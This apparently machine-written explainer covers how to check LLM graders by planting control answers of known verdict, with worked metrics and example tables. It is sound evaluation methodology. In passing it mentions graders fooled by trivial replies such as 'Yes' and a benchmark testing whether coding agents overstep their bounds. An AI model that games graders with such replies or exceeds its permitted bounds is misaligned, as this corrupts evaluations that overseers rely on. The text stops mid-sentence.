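# Testing LLM graders with control answers: correct, wrong and unrelated replies

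## How LLM graders are used and usually checked

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions in free text, which is hard to grade. To measure how often a model is right, developers run it on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key, and then check whether each of perhaps thousands of replies matches the key. People do this well but slowly. Exact string matching, which checks whether the reply and the key are the same text, is fast but fails when the model writes a full sentence and the key is just a name. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) reports an extreme case in which a chat version of Meta's Llama-2 scored 0.25% on trivia questions under exact string matching, while human graders gave it 56.5%.

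The common solution is to have a second language model mark the answers. This model is called a grader, though the research literature also uses "LLM judge" or "verifier". *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), a study of how models recall facts, calls the method common practice for short factual questions. But graders make mistakes too, so somebody has to check them. One check that takes little effort is to insert control answers, whose correct verdicts are known in advance, and count how often the grader gets them wrong.

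### What goes in and what comes out

A grader of this kind receives an instruction, a question, one or more reference answers (the answers on the key) and a candidate answer to mark, and it returns a verdict. Thakur and colleagues prompted the grader to decide from the references whether the candidate answer was right, and to output a single word, "correct" or "incorrect". Their sample question is which Australian Roger Federer beat in the 2003 Wimbledon final, and the reference answer is Mark Philippoussis.

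Other researchers use different formats. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) ask the grader for a single character, 1 if the answer is "factually correct and sufficiently comprehensive" compared with the reference and 0 otherwise. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) send the grader the answers to 30 questions at once and ask for 30 lines of ones and zeros.

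Nothing in any of these set-ups requires the candidate answer to come from a model. A tester can type anything into that slot, and for some entries the right verdict needs no marker at all. On the Federer question, four such entries would be:

| Control answer | Text in the candidate slot | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Correct control | Mark Philippoussis | correct |
| Wrong control | Lleyton Hewitt (another Australian player) | incorrect |
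| Unrelated control | Yes | incorrect |
| Echo control | the question itself, repeated in full | incorrect |

### Agreement with human markers

Most researchers check their graders against human marks rather than control answers. They have people mark a sample of real answers from the models under test, then report how often the grader and the people agree.

Thakur and colleagues did this with unusual care. They chose 400 trivia questions whose answers leave little room for dispute and collected replies from nine models. They instructed human markers in writing to reject an answer less specific than the reference ("December" for "December 20") and to accept one that adds true detail or polite padding. Three people marked a shared set of 1,200 answers, and on average each agreed with the majority verdict 98.5% of the time. The researchers then used one marker per answer to save money, which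 seems reasonable given that agreement.

The check is often much smaller. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili tested how well models find facts in very long texts, and their grader marked 26,160 responses. One person re-marked 60 of them and agreed with the grader on 59, or 98.3%. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 91% to just under 100%. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies that report agreement with experts, which ranges from 66% to 96% with a median of 83%.

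Some researchers compare the grader with a second grader, which is cheaper still. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* two graders built on different companies' models agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 responses. This is decent evidence that the choice of grader hardly affected the results, but weaker evidence that the verdicts were right, because graders can make the same mistakes. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, two graders shared about two-thirds of their errors.

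### From four outcomes to one number

Whenever a grader gives a yes-or-no verdict on an answer that people have also marked, one of four things happens. The grader accepts a right answer, rejects a right answer, accepts a wrong answer or rejects a wrong answer. ("Right" here means that the human markers called it right.) Two error rates follow:

- false rejection rate = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers
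- false acceptance rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers

Statisticians usually work with sensitivity, which is one minus the false rejection rate, and specificity, which is one minus the false acceptance rate. Percent agreement is the number of accepted right answers plus the number of rejected wrong ones, divided by the total number of answers.

Chae and colleagues built a benchmark on South Korean fire-safety law. It includes 876 questions that members of the public had sent to the National Fire Agency, with the agency's official replies as reference answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered the questions and also graded the answers. Two of the researchers then rated the same answers with the relevant legal texts at hand.

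| | Humans: right | Humans: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Grader: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

Agreement is 61.2 + 27.1 = 88.3%, which Chae and colleagues describe as high, but the two error rates are very different. The grader rejected 10.8 of every 72 right answers, a false rejection rate of 15%, and accepted 0.9 of every 28 wrong ones, a false acceptance rate of about 3%. The paper gives percentages without counts, but the second rate is based on very few accepted answers, since 0.9% of even a thousand answers is nine.

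The lopsided errors also distort the score. By the grader's verdicts, GPT-4o got 62.1% of answers right, ten points below the human figure. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) makes the general point that the share of answers an imperfect grader accepts is a biased estimate of the share that are right.

Why so many false rejections? The appendix to *Beyond Case Law* blames short official replies, which lead the grader to penalise answers that go into more detail. One petitioner asked whether any part of an open-air vehicle ramp can do without fire detectors. The agency named one likely exemption and advised a word with the local fire station. GPT-4o listed eight exemptions, including that one; the human markers accepted the answer and the grader rejected it. (Elsewhere in the same paper Chae and colleagues blame answers that are too vague, so the diagnosis is not settled.)

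The human verdicts can also be disputed. In the appendix's example of a false acceptance, the answer refers a military unit to the fire authorities, while the official reply refers it to the Ministry of National Defense. The table lists this as a wrong answer that the grader accepted. According to the commentary beside it, however, the answer is equivalent to the official one and the grader was wrong to require the ministry's name. That criticism would make sense only if the grader had rejected the answer. The two human markers agreed well overall, but real answers to legal questions do produce cases like this.

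### Correcting for chance

A well-known weakness of percent agreement is that a grader can score high without reading the answers if most of them are correct. In the experiment by Thakur and colleagues, human markers accepted 91.5% of the trivia answers from GPT-4 Turbo, another OpenAI model, so a grader that always printed "correct" would agree with the humans on 91.5% of those answers.

Scott's pi, which the social psychologist William Scott introduced in 1955, subtracts the agreement that two markers would reach by chance:

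π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The chance term is m² + (1 − m)², where m is the average of the shares of answers that the two markers accept. This is the probability that two markers agree if each accepts answers at random at the rate m.

For the legal table, the humans accept 72.0% and the grader 62.1%, so the mean rate is m = 0.6705. Chance agreement is 0.6705² + 0.3295² = 0.558, which gives π = (0.883 − 0.558) ÷ (1 − 0.558), or about 0.74. The always-"correct" grader scores −0.04.

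Cohen's kappa uses the same outer formula but calculates chance agreement from each marker's own acceptance rate: 0.720 × 0.621 + 0.280 × 0.379 = 0.553 for the legal table. Thakur and colleagues object that this baseline absorbs the average difference between the two markers, which is part of what a check should detect. Their appendix on the problems of kappa defines Scott's pi correctly, with averaged rates. The formula labelled Scott's pi in their later appendix on metrics multiplies the separate rates, so anyone who copies it will calculate Cohen's kappa instead. The two values are almost the same here (0.735 for Scott's pi and 0.738 for Cohen's kappa), but the gap widens as the markers' acceptance rates move apart.

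Both coefficients are in current use. *Ask or Answer* (2026), on how chatbots should respond to health misinformation, follows Thakur and colleagues in reporting percent agreement together with Scott's pi. Correcting for chance agreement separates graders that have similar percent agreement. In the trivia experiment, one small model, Llama-3 8B, agreed with humans on more than 80% of answers but had a pi of only 0.59.

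Pi cannot distinguish a strict grader from a lenient one. *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of open questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, reports 89.5% agreement between its grader and one human reviewer and 87.0% with another. The legal figure falls between these two, and the kappas (0.69 and 0.64) are also close to the legal result. Yet the main error in *BLUEX v2* was false acceptance, the opposite of what Chae and colleagues found.

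### The sample behind the figure

An agreement figure describes a grader and a sample jointly. Suppose that the legal grader keeps exactly the same error rates, 15% and 3.2%, and only the share of right answers changes. Simple arithmetic gives:

| Share of right answers in the sample | Percent agreement | Scott's pi |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.4% | 0.82 |
| 50% | 90.9% | 0.82 |
| 72% (the real sample) | 88.3% | 0.74 |
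| 95% | 85.6% | 0.32 |

The same grader looks excellent on a weak model's answers but poor, by Scott's pi, on a very strong model's. Kappa has the same problem. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests whether coding agents overstep their bounds, reports kappas of −0.01 and −0.02 for one grader on two kinds of violation. Both kinds were so rare that chance agreement was close to 1, so a few disagreements pushed kappa below zero even though raw agreement stayed high.

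Sometimes researchers choose the proportion of accepted and rejected answers in the sample. For *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people marked 400 answers, half of which the grader had accepted and half rejected. Kappa between the grader and each of the two was 0.97 and 0.93. These values are high, but they apply to an even split that the researchers chose. Because the answers were sampled by verdict, the two error rates can't be calculated directly from the table; one would first have to weight each half by its share of all the verdicts.

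*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues for assessing graders by sensitivity and specificity. Each is a rate within the right answers or within the wrong ones, so it does not change with the proportions of right and wrong answers. This seems correct, and it is a good reason to publish the four-cell table, as Chae and colleagues did. However, it assumes that right answers are all equally hard to recognise, and likewise wrong answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using the same pair of rates for different models without justification.

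*CulturalRiddles* shows how far the assumption can fail. Its graders agreed with human markers about as well as the humans agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.79 to 0.81. But the graders rejected about 5% of the answers that people had labelled simply correct, and 25% to 29% of those that were valid but different from the expected solution. The false rejection rate therefore depends on how many unconventional solutions are in the sample. The healthcare review cites a sharper drop, in which the kappa between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and human annotators fell from 0.78 to 0.24 once researchers had altered the medical concepts it was validating. A different mix of right and wrong cases may explain part of that fall, but probably not all of it.

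The false acceptance rate of 3% in the legal example has the same limit. It covers only the wrong answers that GPT-4o writes about fire-safety law, which tend to be fluent and on topic. One of them, for example, cites the sprinkler standard instead of the energy storage standard and concludes that the two systems may share a water inlet. A sample of such answers will rarely include a bare "Yes" or the question repeated back, so the rate doesn't show how the grader would treat either, however large the sample. To find out, a tester has to add such replies deliberately. Thakur and colleagues did this, and some graders that agreed fairly well with humans on real answers accepted many of the planted ones.

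## Designing correct, wrong and unrelated control answers

Thakur and colleagues used control replies whose correct verdicts are certain: a reference answer word for word, "Yes", "Sure" and the question itself. But these replies look nothing like most of what models write. A tester can make controls more realistic by rephrasing the reference or picking a plausible wrong name, but each change makes the correct verdict less certain, and a control with a doubtful label is no more useful than any other unmarked answer.

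Whether a control answer is correct depends on the reference and the grading instruction. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) holds that an ideal grader judges the candidate answer against whatever reference it receives. For example, "Mark Philippoussis" is a correct control only if the reference names him. If a tester deliberately replaces that reference with a false one, the same reply becomes a wrong control.

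### Correct controls

A verbatim copy of the reference answer is the safest correct control, since any grader that compares meaning or text should accept it. A grader instructed to reward explanation could still mark it down. The grading prompt in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) prevents this by stating that a response needs no reasoning or derivation and that a concise answer is enough.

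When a question has several references, it is better to choose at random which one to copy as the correct control answer. Thakur and colleagues found that graders are more likely to accept an answer when its matching reference comes early in the list, so always copying the first reference makes the test easiest. In one of their examples, reordering the references changed a small Llama-2 model's verdict on "Granite City", a nickname for Aberdeen.

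A listed alias (another accepted name on the key) tests whether the grader uses the accepted answers after the first one. But alias lists contain junk. The trivia key for a question about the artist Peter Blake includes "Peter Balke", and the Aberdeen key includes "Granite City (disambiguation)", which looks like the title of a Wikipedia index page. A grader that rejects "Peter Balke" is arguably right, so someone should read the list before using it.

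A paraphrase tests whether the grader compares meaning, but only if it keeps the original meaning, which software can't guarantee. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) automatically altered students' science answers and had a language model grade them. Swapping words for synonyms reduced the grader's agreement with the human labels more than typing errors, scanning errors or full paraphrases did. The researchers examined two synonym-swapped answers that the grader had wrongly rejected, according to the labels, and reported that a swap can change the meaning or break the grammar. Some of the grader's apparent weakness may therefore have come from faulty test answers. A person should compare each paraphrase with the reference answer before using it in the test.

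The most realistic correct control puts the reference answer inside a long sentence, as chatbots do. Under the marking rules for the trivia experiment, however, added detail is acceptable only if it is true, so if a sentence about a tennis final also gives the score, the tester has to look it up. A sentence that only restates the question, such as "The Australian whom Federer beat in the 2003 Wimbledon final was Mark Philippoussis," avoids this extra check.

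### Wrong controls

The easiest wrong control to make is the reference answer to another question. A short program can assign these by shuffling the answer key, which requires no knowledge of the subject. Two questions may share an answer, especially if the answers are numbers or countries, so the program has to discard any draw that matches the question's own reference or an alias of it. A random draw can also be too easy to reject, such as "Barbour", the name of a jacket maker, for a question about cricketers.

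A wrong entity of the right type, such as Lleyton Hewitt for the Federer question, is closer to the errors models make. When Thakur and colleagues classified the errors of one Llama-2 model by hand, 86.9% involved a wrong entity. Testers can take such names from the wrong answers of real models. These names are suitable only where the question has exactly one right answer. If a question asks for any Tudor monarch and the key lists Henry VIII, "Mary I" is also correct.

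A negated answer, such as "It was not Mark Philippoussis", contains the whole reference and denies it. It helps detect graders that accept any answer containing the right name. A negated answer is reliably wrong when the reference is a single name, but may not be when the reference is longer, because denying one clause can leave the others intact. For a yes/no question, the negation is just the opposite answer.

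Near misses are the hardest to construct. Thakur and colleagues illustrate their error codes with a question about the five monarchs of the House of Tudor, excluding Lady Jane Grey. The examples would make tempting controls, but not all of them isolate one mistake:

| Error | Example answer | As a control |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entity | James I in place of Henry VIII | Clean, since only one name differs |
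| Too many entities | All five, plus James I | Clean |
| Too few entities | Henry VII, Edward VI, Mary I and James I | Contains a wrong name as well, so a rejection need not mean that the grader noticed the gap |
| Under-specified | Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth | Many people would accept it |

For the third row, it would be better to delete only Elizabeth I. Changing one thing at a time also makes it possible to pair each near miss with a correct control that differs only at that point.

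The under-specified answer is wrong only because the human markers had a written rule against answers less specific than the reference. The grading prompt that Thakur and colleagues print for the main experiment lacks that rule, although two longer variants include it or something close to it. A tester using this control should add the rule to the prompt first. Otherwise, a grader that accepts the answer may only be applying a different standard from the tester's.

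*AgentGym2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, includes examples of partly correct answers in its grading prompt. For the reference answer "Malia and Sasha", Barack Obama's daughters, the prompt lists both "Malia" alone and "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" as incorrect. Testers can therefore label similar near misses as wrong much more confidently, but they can't use these two examples as controls because the prompt already gives their verdicts.

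### Unrelated and echo controls

An unrelated control uses the same text for every question, so it takes seconds to write and can run across an entire benchmark. Researchers have tried several kinds besides "Yes" and "Sure". *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tests ten fixed replies, including a lone colon and single words or characters from other languages. Deng and colleagues used the bare heading "Solution". The results for each reply are worth counting separately, because "Yes" could pass for agreement, a heading looks like the start of an answer, and a colon has almost no content.

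A blank reply needs more care because some software drops empty answers before the grader sees them, in which case the test measures the software, not the grader. The grading instruction should also cover blank replies. One prompt in *AbstentionBench* (2025), a benchmark on whether models decline unanswerable questions, directs the grader to output "incorrect" if the response is empty or doesn't match the references.

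Deng and colleagues also planted "I don't know", which differs from an unrelated reply because it responds to the question without answering it. A grader with only two labels should mark it incorrect. The prompt in *AgentGym2* has a third label, NOT_ATTEMPTED, for replies that neither include the important information nor contradict it, and it lists "I don't know" as an example. By the same criteria, "Yes" would count as not attempted on the question about Obama's daughters, although none of the prompt's examples are that irrelevant. With these three labels, it is sensible to count any label except CORRECT as a pass.

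The echo control belongs in its own category because it is on topic and contains every name and technical term in the question, but doesn't answer the question. A grader that relied on shared vocabulary would reject "Yes" but might well accept the echo. Wrong controls don't cover this case either, because they all make a claim that the grader can compare with the reference.

Repeating the question is a poor control answer for multiple-choice questions because it also repeats the options, including the correct one, and a lenient grading instruction could justify accepting that. The tester can leave the options out of the reply or skip these questions.

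### How a control loses its label

A fixed reply meant as an unrelated control can happen to be correct. On a benchmark with yes/no questions, "Yes" will exactly match some reference answers, and "Sure" will be a fair paraphrase of them. Other fixed replies can have the same problem. For example, "Solution" correctly answers a chemistry question about what salt forms when it dissolves in water. Before the run, a program should compare every fixed reply with every reference and alias, and a person should remove the yes/no questions.

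Wrong answer keys cause the opposite problem: if the reference is false, a grader may detect the error and reject the verbatim control. Whether that rejection is a mistake depends on the grader's instructions. The prompt in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* makes the supplied answer authoritative and forbids the grader to dispute it based on its own attempt, so rejecting the control is a clear mistake. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), the grader first checks whether the reference is an answer to the question at all, and if not, outputs a separate label and stops. This check catches a name given as the answer to a question about a date, but probably not a wrong name given as the answer to a "who" question. With either prompt, the tester should read every rejected verbatim control by hand, since there will usually be few of them and some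 will turn out to be errors in the benchmark.

A script cannot parse every verdict. The longest prompt that Thakur and colleagues tried requires a one-word verdict, but its next sentence, left over from the instructions for human markers, allows "maybe correct" or "maybe incorrect" when the grader is unsure. If the script counted every unexpected output as "incorrect", a grader that produced gibberish whenever the reply was "Yes" would get a perfect score on unrelated controls. A script that searches for the word "correct" is worse, because it also matches "incorrect". *AbstentionBench* uses a revised version of Thakur and colleagues' prompt for its reasoning questions to reduce invalid verdicts. This helps, but some usually remain, and for each kind of control the tester should report the number of invalid verdicts alongside the numbers of acceptances and rejections.

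For the same reason, controls should go through every other step between the model's answer and the final score. They need the same prompt, with the references in the same order, and the same parser (the script that turns the grader's output into a verdict). If the real system first extracts a final answer from a long reply, the control has to enter before that step. The other answers in a batch matter too. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili had their grader mark 30 answers at once, and grading thirty "Yes" replies together would be a different task from grading one "Yes" among 29 ordinary answers. Deng and colleagues set up their controls well by keeping the dataset's questions, reference answers and rubric and replacing only the students' replies.

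### Earlier practice with human raters and school tests

Planted items are older than LLM graders. Researchers who pay anonymous online workers to rate machine translations have long needed a way to spot people who click at random. One protocol, which its designers tried on translations between Spanish and English, gives each worker batches of 100 translations to rate on a sliding scale. Seventy are real system outputs. The other thirty are controls:

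- ten human reference translations
- ten damaged copies of system outputs in the same batch
- ten exact repeats of system outputs in the same batch

When workers rate how well a translation preserves the meaning, the designers damage it by deleting a run of words, from one word in a two-word or three-word translation to a fifth of any translation longer than 20 words. When workers rate fluency, the designers repeat two of the translation's words in the wrong place. At least 40 other items separate the translations in each pair. The designers keep a worker's ratings only if a statistical test at the 5% level confirms that the worker's scores differ more between original and damaged copy than between original and repeat. They do not set a score that a damaged translation should get.

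The reference translations are the human equivalent of the verbatim correct control. In the meaning task, the worker sees the reference in grey and identical text below it in black. The designers report that this check caught many workers, even though it seems too obvious to be useful.

Such screening can also be too strict. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn argue in *Towards Efficient Machine Translation Evaluation by Modelling Annotators* that the quality checks then used for translation rating were overly conservative and added time and expense. They propose keeping all the workers and accounting for differences in their reliability.

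*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) proposes planting errors among the labels that a language model assigns to search results, to test the people who check them. Reviewers who don't object to deliberately flipped labels are probably approving everything. The paper also describes a search test at the design company Canva, in which a language model invents a target document, then others "near" to it and "distant" from it, and then the query. Because the right result is known from the start, nobody has to mark it. Wrong control answers at several distances from the reference answer apply much the same idea to grading.

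The closest precedent comes from the scoring of school tests. Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020), in *Don’t take “nswvtnvakgxpm” for an answer*, produced 25,000 nonsense answers to ten test questions and submitted them to two automatic scorers. One scorer relied on counts of short strings of letters and words, and the other was a small neural network. Neither was a large language model. The nonsense ranged from random letters to fragments of real student answers, lists of nouns on the topic and good answers with the words shuffled. Every answer should have scored zero. On average, the count-based scorer gave zero to about 77% of them and the neural network to 53%. The count-based scorer gave full marks to the string in the paper's title, apparently because letter pairs such as "kg" were common in good answers.

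Ding and colleagues also had to make sure their nonsense answers were wrong. In a pilot, a simple language model trained on student answers generated many correct ones, so they dropped it. They restricted the word lists to nouns because other words might have combined into something a teacher would accept. Shuffling the words works for their questions, which call for a sentence or more, but it would fail on short answers, where a reversed name such as "Philippoussis Mark" is still right.

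Their attempts to repair the scorers show why correct controls should accompany the nonsense. After they removed the features based on letter strings and single words, the count-based scorer rejected most kinds of nonsense completely, but it would also reject answers from students who spell badly. A filter for non-words flagged about 3.6% of real answers, and a filter based on word probability flagged more than half. A misspelled right answer is therefore a useful addition to the correct controls, if the grading instruction allows spelling errors.

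### Rubric scores and pairwise comparison

Some graders award points or choose among several labels according to a rubric, a written list of what earns credit. An unrelated reply should still get the lowest score, and the verbatim reference should get the highest if it covers every point in the rubric. A terse reference may not cover them all if the rubric also gives credit for reasoning.

The exact score for an answer between clearly correct and clearly wrong is uncertain, even for real answers. Deng and colleagues used a science dataset with sets of two, three and five labels, and their grader's accuracy fell from 76% with two labels to 57% with five. The five-label set distinguishes "irrelevant" from "non-domain", and it is hard to say which fits the one-word answer "Solution". Deng and colleagues sensibly counted both as rejections, along with "contradictory".

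Testers should count partial credit separately. On real student answers, the same grader often marked irrelevant replies "partially correct", and a tester who records only whether an answer received full marks would miss this error. The translation protocol offers a good way to test near misses. The tester takes a full answer, deletes the sentence that earns one rubric point, and checks that the score falls. This requires knowing only which version is better.

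In pairwise comparison, the grader picks the better of two answers, so the label applies to the pair. Pairing the reference with a wrong name or with "Yes" is safe because the reference is clearly better. Pairing a wrong name with "Yes" is unsafe because both answers fail and reasonable people could prefer either. Pairing the reference with a real model's answer is also unsafe, since the model's answer may be just as good and better explained.

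Thakur and colleagues list position bias, a preference for an answer because of where it appears, among the known problems of LLM graders. Testers should therefore run each pair of answers in both orders. They can also put the same answer in both slots as a further control. The grader should then declare a tie or, if it has to choose, pick each slot about half the time over many questions.

A tester can also submit the same fixed reply to every question, as if it came from a model, and have the grader compare it with real answers. The correct verdict in any single comparison is then less certain, since the real answer may be empty or absurd, but the fixed reply should lose nearly every time. Deng and colleagues cite work by Zheng and others in which fixed replies won surprisingly often.

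### A control set for one question

The trivia experiment includes the question "Who was the first cricketer to score 10,000 test runs?" The references are Sunil Gavaskar, Sunil Manohar Gavaskar, SM Gavaskar, Sunny gavaskar and Gavaskar. Suppose that the grader has two labels and an instruction to accept true extra detail, forgive spelling and reject answers less specific than the reference. A full set of controls could look like this:

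| Control | Text in the candidate slot | Right verdict | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, verbatim | Sunil Gavaskar | correct | The key is right |
| Correct, alias | SM Gavaskar | correct | The alias is genuine |
| Correct, paraphrase | The Indian opening batsman Gavaskar | correct | He was Indian and opened the batting |
| Correct, long sentence | Sunil Gavaskar was the first cricketer to score 10,000 runs in Test matches. | correct | The sentence adds no new claim |
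| Correct, misspelled | Sunil Gavasker | correct | No other cricketer has this name |
| Wrong, another question's answer | Barbour | incorrect | It matches no alias |
| Wrong entity | Sachin Tendulkar | incorrect | He reached the mark later |
| Wrong entity, long sentence | Sachin Tendulkar was the first cricketer to score 10,000 runs in Test matches. | incorrect | Only the name differs from the correct version |
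| Wrong, negated | It was not Sunil Gavaskar. | incorrect | The denial covers the whole answer |
| Near miss, extra name | Sunil Gavaskar and Sachin Tendulkar | incorrect | Only one person can be first |
| Near miss, shared surname | Rohan Gavaskar | incorrect | He is a different cricketer, Sunil's son |
| Near miss, under-specified | An Indian batsman | incorrect | The instruction requires a specific answer |
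| Unrelated | Yes | incorrect | This is not a yes/no question |
| Unrelated | Sure | incorrect | As for "Yes" |
| Unrelated, punctuation | : | incorrect | The parser does not strip it |
| Unrelated, bare heading | Solution | incorrect | It matches no alias |
| Unrelated, blank | (nothing) | incorrect | The reply reaches the grader |
| Echo | Who was the first cricketer to score 10,000 test runs? | incorrect | The question does not contain the answer |

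The long sentence about Tendulkar is a real reply from Mistral 7B, one of the models in the experiment. Thakur and colleagues also used a non-LLM baseline that accepts any reply containing one of the references. It would grade 14 of these 18 rows correctly, including every unrelated control and the echo. Its four errors would be rejecting the misspelled name and accepting the negated answer, the extra name and Rohan Gavaskar.

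## What verdicts on control answers can establish

Simple text matching passes the verbatim and unrelated controls for the cricket question, but it is a poor grader. Passing these controls therefore can't show that a grader is good, though failing them is more informative. How much we can conclude from either result depends on how graders make errors, and the simplest description of those errors needs only two numbers.

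### A grader that sometimes guesses

Thakur and colleagues suppose that a grader judges an answer properly with probability Pc. Otherwise, its verdict does not depend on the answer and is "correct" with probability P+, which they call leniency bias.

The grader can accept a right answer either by judging it properly or by guessing "correct", but it can accept a wrong answer only by guessing. So:

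- share of right answers accepted = Pc + (1 − Pc) × P+
- share of wrong answers accepted = (1 − Pc) × P+

The second line is the false acceptance rate. One minus the first line is the false rejection rate, which works out as (1 − Pc) × (1 − P+). When the two error rates are added, P+ cancels and 1 − Pc remains. Rearranging gives:

- Pc = 1 − (false acceptance rate + false rejection rate)
- P+ = false acceptance rate ÷ (false acceptance rate + false rejection rate)

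Pc therefore measures how much error there is in total, and P+ the part of it that consists of false acceptances. (Anyone who works from the paper's appendix should note that its "true positive rate" is a share of all answers, not of the right ones.)

Pc is the same quantity as Youden's J, which comes from W. J. Youden's 1950 paper on diagnostic tests and is usually written as sensitivity plus specificity minus one. *Balanced Accuracy* recommends choosing graders by J because percent agreement and similar measures can favour a grader that distorts the scores.

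Thakur and colleagues report Pc and P+ for each grader, and multiplying them out gives the error rates. The last two columns below check these rates. Human markers accepted 69.8% of the answers, averaged over the nine models in the experiment, so each pair of error rates implies the average score the grader should have given.

| Grader | Pc | P+ | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Implied average score | Actual average score |
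|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 9.0% | 4.0% | 69.7% | 68.6% |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 11.7% | 1.3% | 72.4% | 72.4% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 33.7% | 0.3% | 79.7% | 79.4% |

These three fit well, but some of the other printed values do not. For JudgeLM, a small model trained for grading, the paper gives a P+ of 0.19, which implies an average score of about 54%. The scores in the paper's table average 75%. A P+ of 0.81 would imply 73%, so 0.19 may be the complement, printed by mistake. The values for Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B also imply scores 12 or 13 points too low. It is safer not to use the values for any of these models.

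Llama-2 70B accepts a third of all wrong answers. At these rates it would still agree with the human markers about 90% of the time, because most of the answers are right and it almost never rejects a right one. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which calls the same quantity the discrimination gap, warns about this kind of grader.

P+ is also the true score at which false acceptances, which raise a model's measured score, cancel out false rejections, which lower it. A grader therefore overrates models whose true score is below P+ and underrates those above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives the same threshold from sensitivity and specificity. For Llama-3 70B the threshold is 90%, and it did overrate all eight models that humans scored below 90%. GPT-4 Turbo fits less well, because its threshold of 69% means it should have overrated the four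 weakest models, but it underrated three of them. The name "leniency bias" is therefore slightly misleading, because GPT-4 Turbo has a P+ well above one half and still gave lower scores than the humans on average.

Thakur and colleagues offer as validation that Pc correlates with Scott's pi at 0.98 across graders. This is weak evidence that the model describes what graders do, since both numbers come from the same four counts. The model's two parameters, Pc and P+, can also reproduce any two error rates that sum to less than one, so the fit would be perfect even if no grader ever guessed. They are best treated as a convenient way to rewrite the error rates.

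### One rate for every kind of wrong answer

A tester could refute one prediction of the model. If the grader's guesses don't depend on the answer, it must accept every kind of wrong answer at the same rate. Llama-2 70B, for example, should accept about 34% each of wrong names, vague answers and "Yes" replies.

A false acceptance rate measured on real answers can't confirm this because it is an average. A grader with a 9% rate, like GPT-4 Turbo, might accept 9% of every kind of wrong answer. Or it might accept 2% of wrong names and 60% of under-specified answers, if under-specified answers make up 12% of the wrong ones (0.88 × 2% + 0.12 × 60% ≈ 9%). GPT-4 Turbo is closer to the second case, since in a hand-coded sample it caught nearly all the wrong names but only a third of the under-specified answers. The average also leaves out replies that no model wrote, such as a bare "Yes".

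The rates at which a grader accepts right and wrong answers also depend on who wrote the answers. The printed values imply that Gemma 2B, a small Google model, accepts 54% of wrong answers and a larger share of right ones. If those rates held for every model's answers, it would give every model a score of at least 54%, but it gave the chat version of Llama-2 13B 41%.

Separate controls test the assumption that a grader accepts every kind of wrong reply at the same rate. The tester submits wrong names, near misses, unrelated replies and echoes for the same questions and compares the acceptance rates. If the rates differ by more than chance would explain, the tester should report a false acceptance rate for each kind of reply instead of a single rate for that grader.

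### Reading the pattern of verdicts

The combination of verdicts on correct, wrong and unrelated controls often points to a cause. The table below shows the pure patterns, but real graders give mixtures of them. "Accepted" therefore means nearly always accepted for correct controls, and accepted far more often than they should be for wrong and unrelated ones.

| Correct | Wrong | Unrelated | What it suggests | Next test |
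|---|---|---|---|---|
| accepted | accepted | accepted | The verdict does not depend on the reply, or the parser finds "correct" inside "incorrect" | Read some raw outputs; submit a blank reply |
| rejected | rejected | rejected | The grader always outputs "incorrect", the reply never reaches it, or the parser counts invalid outputs as rejections | Print the full prompt; count invalid verdicts |
| accepted | rejected | accepted | The grader compares rival answers with the reference but mishandles replies that contain no answer | Try other fixed replies and the echo; repeat without the reference |
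| accepted | accepted | rejected | The grader checks that the reply looks like an answer, not that it matches the reference | Try another question's answer; use a swapped reference |
| often rejected | rejected | rejected | The grader is too strict or overrules the reference, or the answer key has errors | Read the rejected items; try aliases; use a swapped reference |
| accepted | rejected | rejected | No gross fault | Try near misses; have people mark real answers |

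The first two patterns correspond to Pc = 0, with P+ = 1 for the first and P+ = 0 for the second. They are worth ruling out first because a bug in the software around the grader may cause them, and that takes minutes to fix. The third and fourth patterns can't occur in the two-parameter model because each needs two different false acceptance rates.

In the fourth pattern, a grader that accepts "Sachin Tendulkar" as the first cricketer to score 10,000 Test runs, when the reference is Sunil Gavaskar, may be ignoring the reference or matching answers to it too loosely. Swapping the reference helps to distinguish these explanations. With Tendulkar as the reference, a grader that follows it should accept Tendulkar and reject Gavaskar. If the verdicts don't change, the reference has no influence on them.

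A grader can also reach a correct verdict for a bad reason. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests whether graders can use a deliberately incomplete record to check that a document is up to date, and it scores each finding by the grader's stated reason. A one-word verdict includes no reason, and asking for one changes the prompt and therefore the test. Matched pairs can partly substitute for a stated reason. If the grader accepts the long sentence naming Gavaskar but rejects the same sentence naming Tendulkar, and does this consistently across many questions, the name must be making the difference.

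### How many controls are enough

In the trivia experiment there were 400 questions, so each fixed reply could get 400 verdicts. If a grader gets a share p of n verdicts wrong, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For 400 items:

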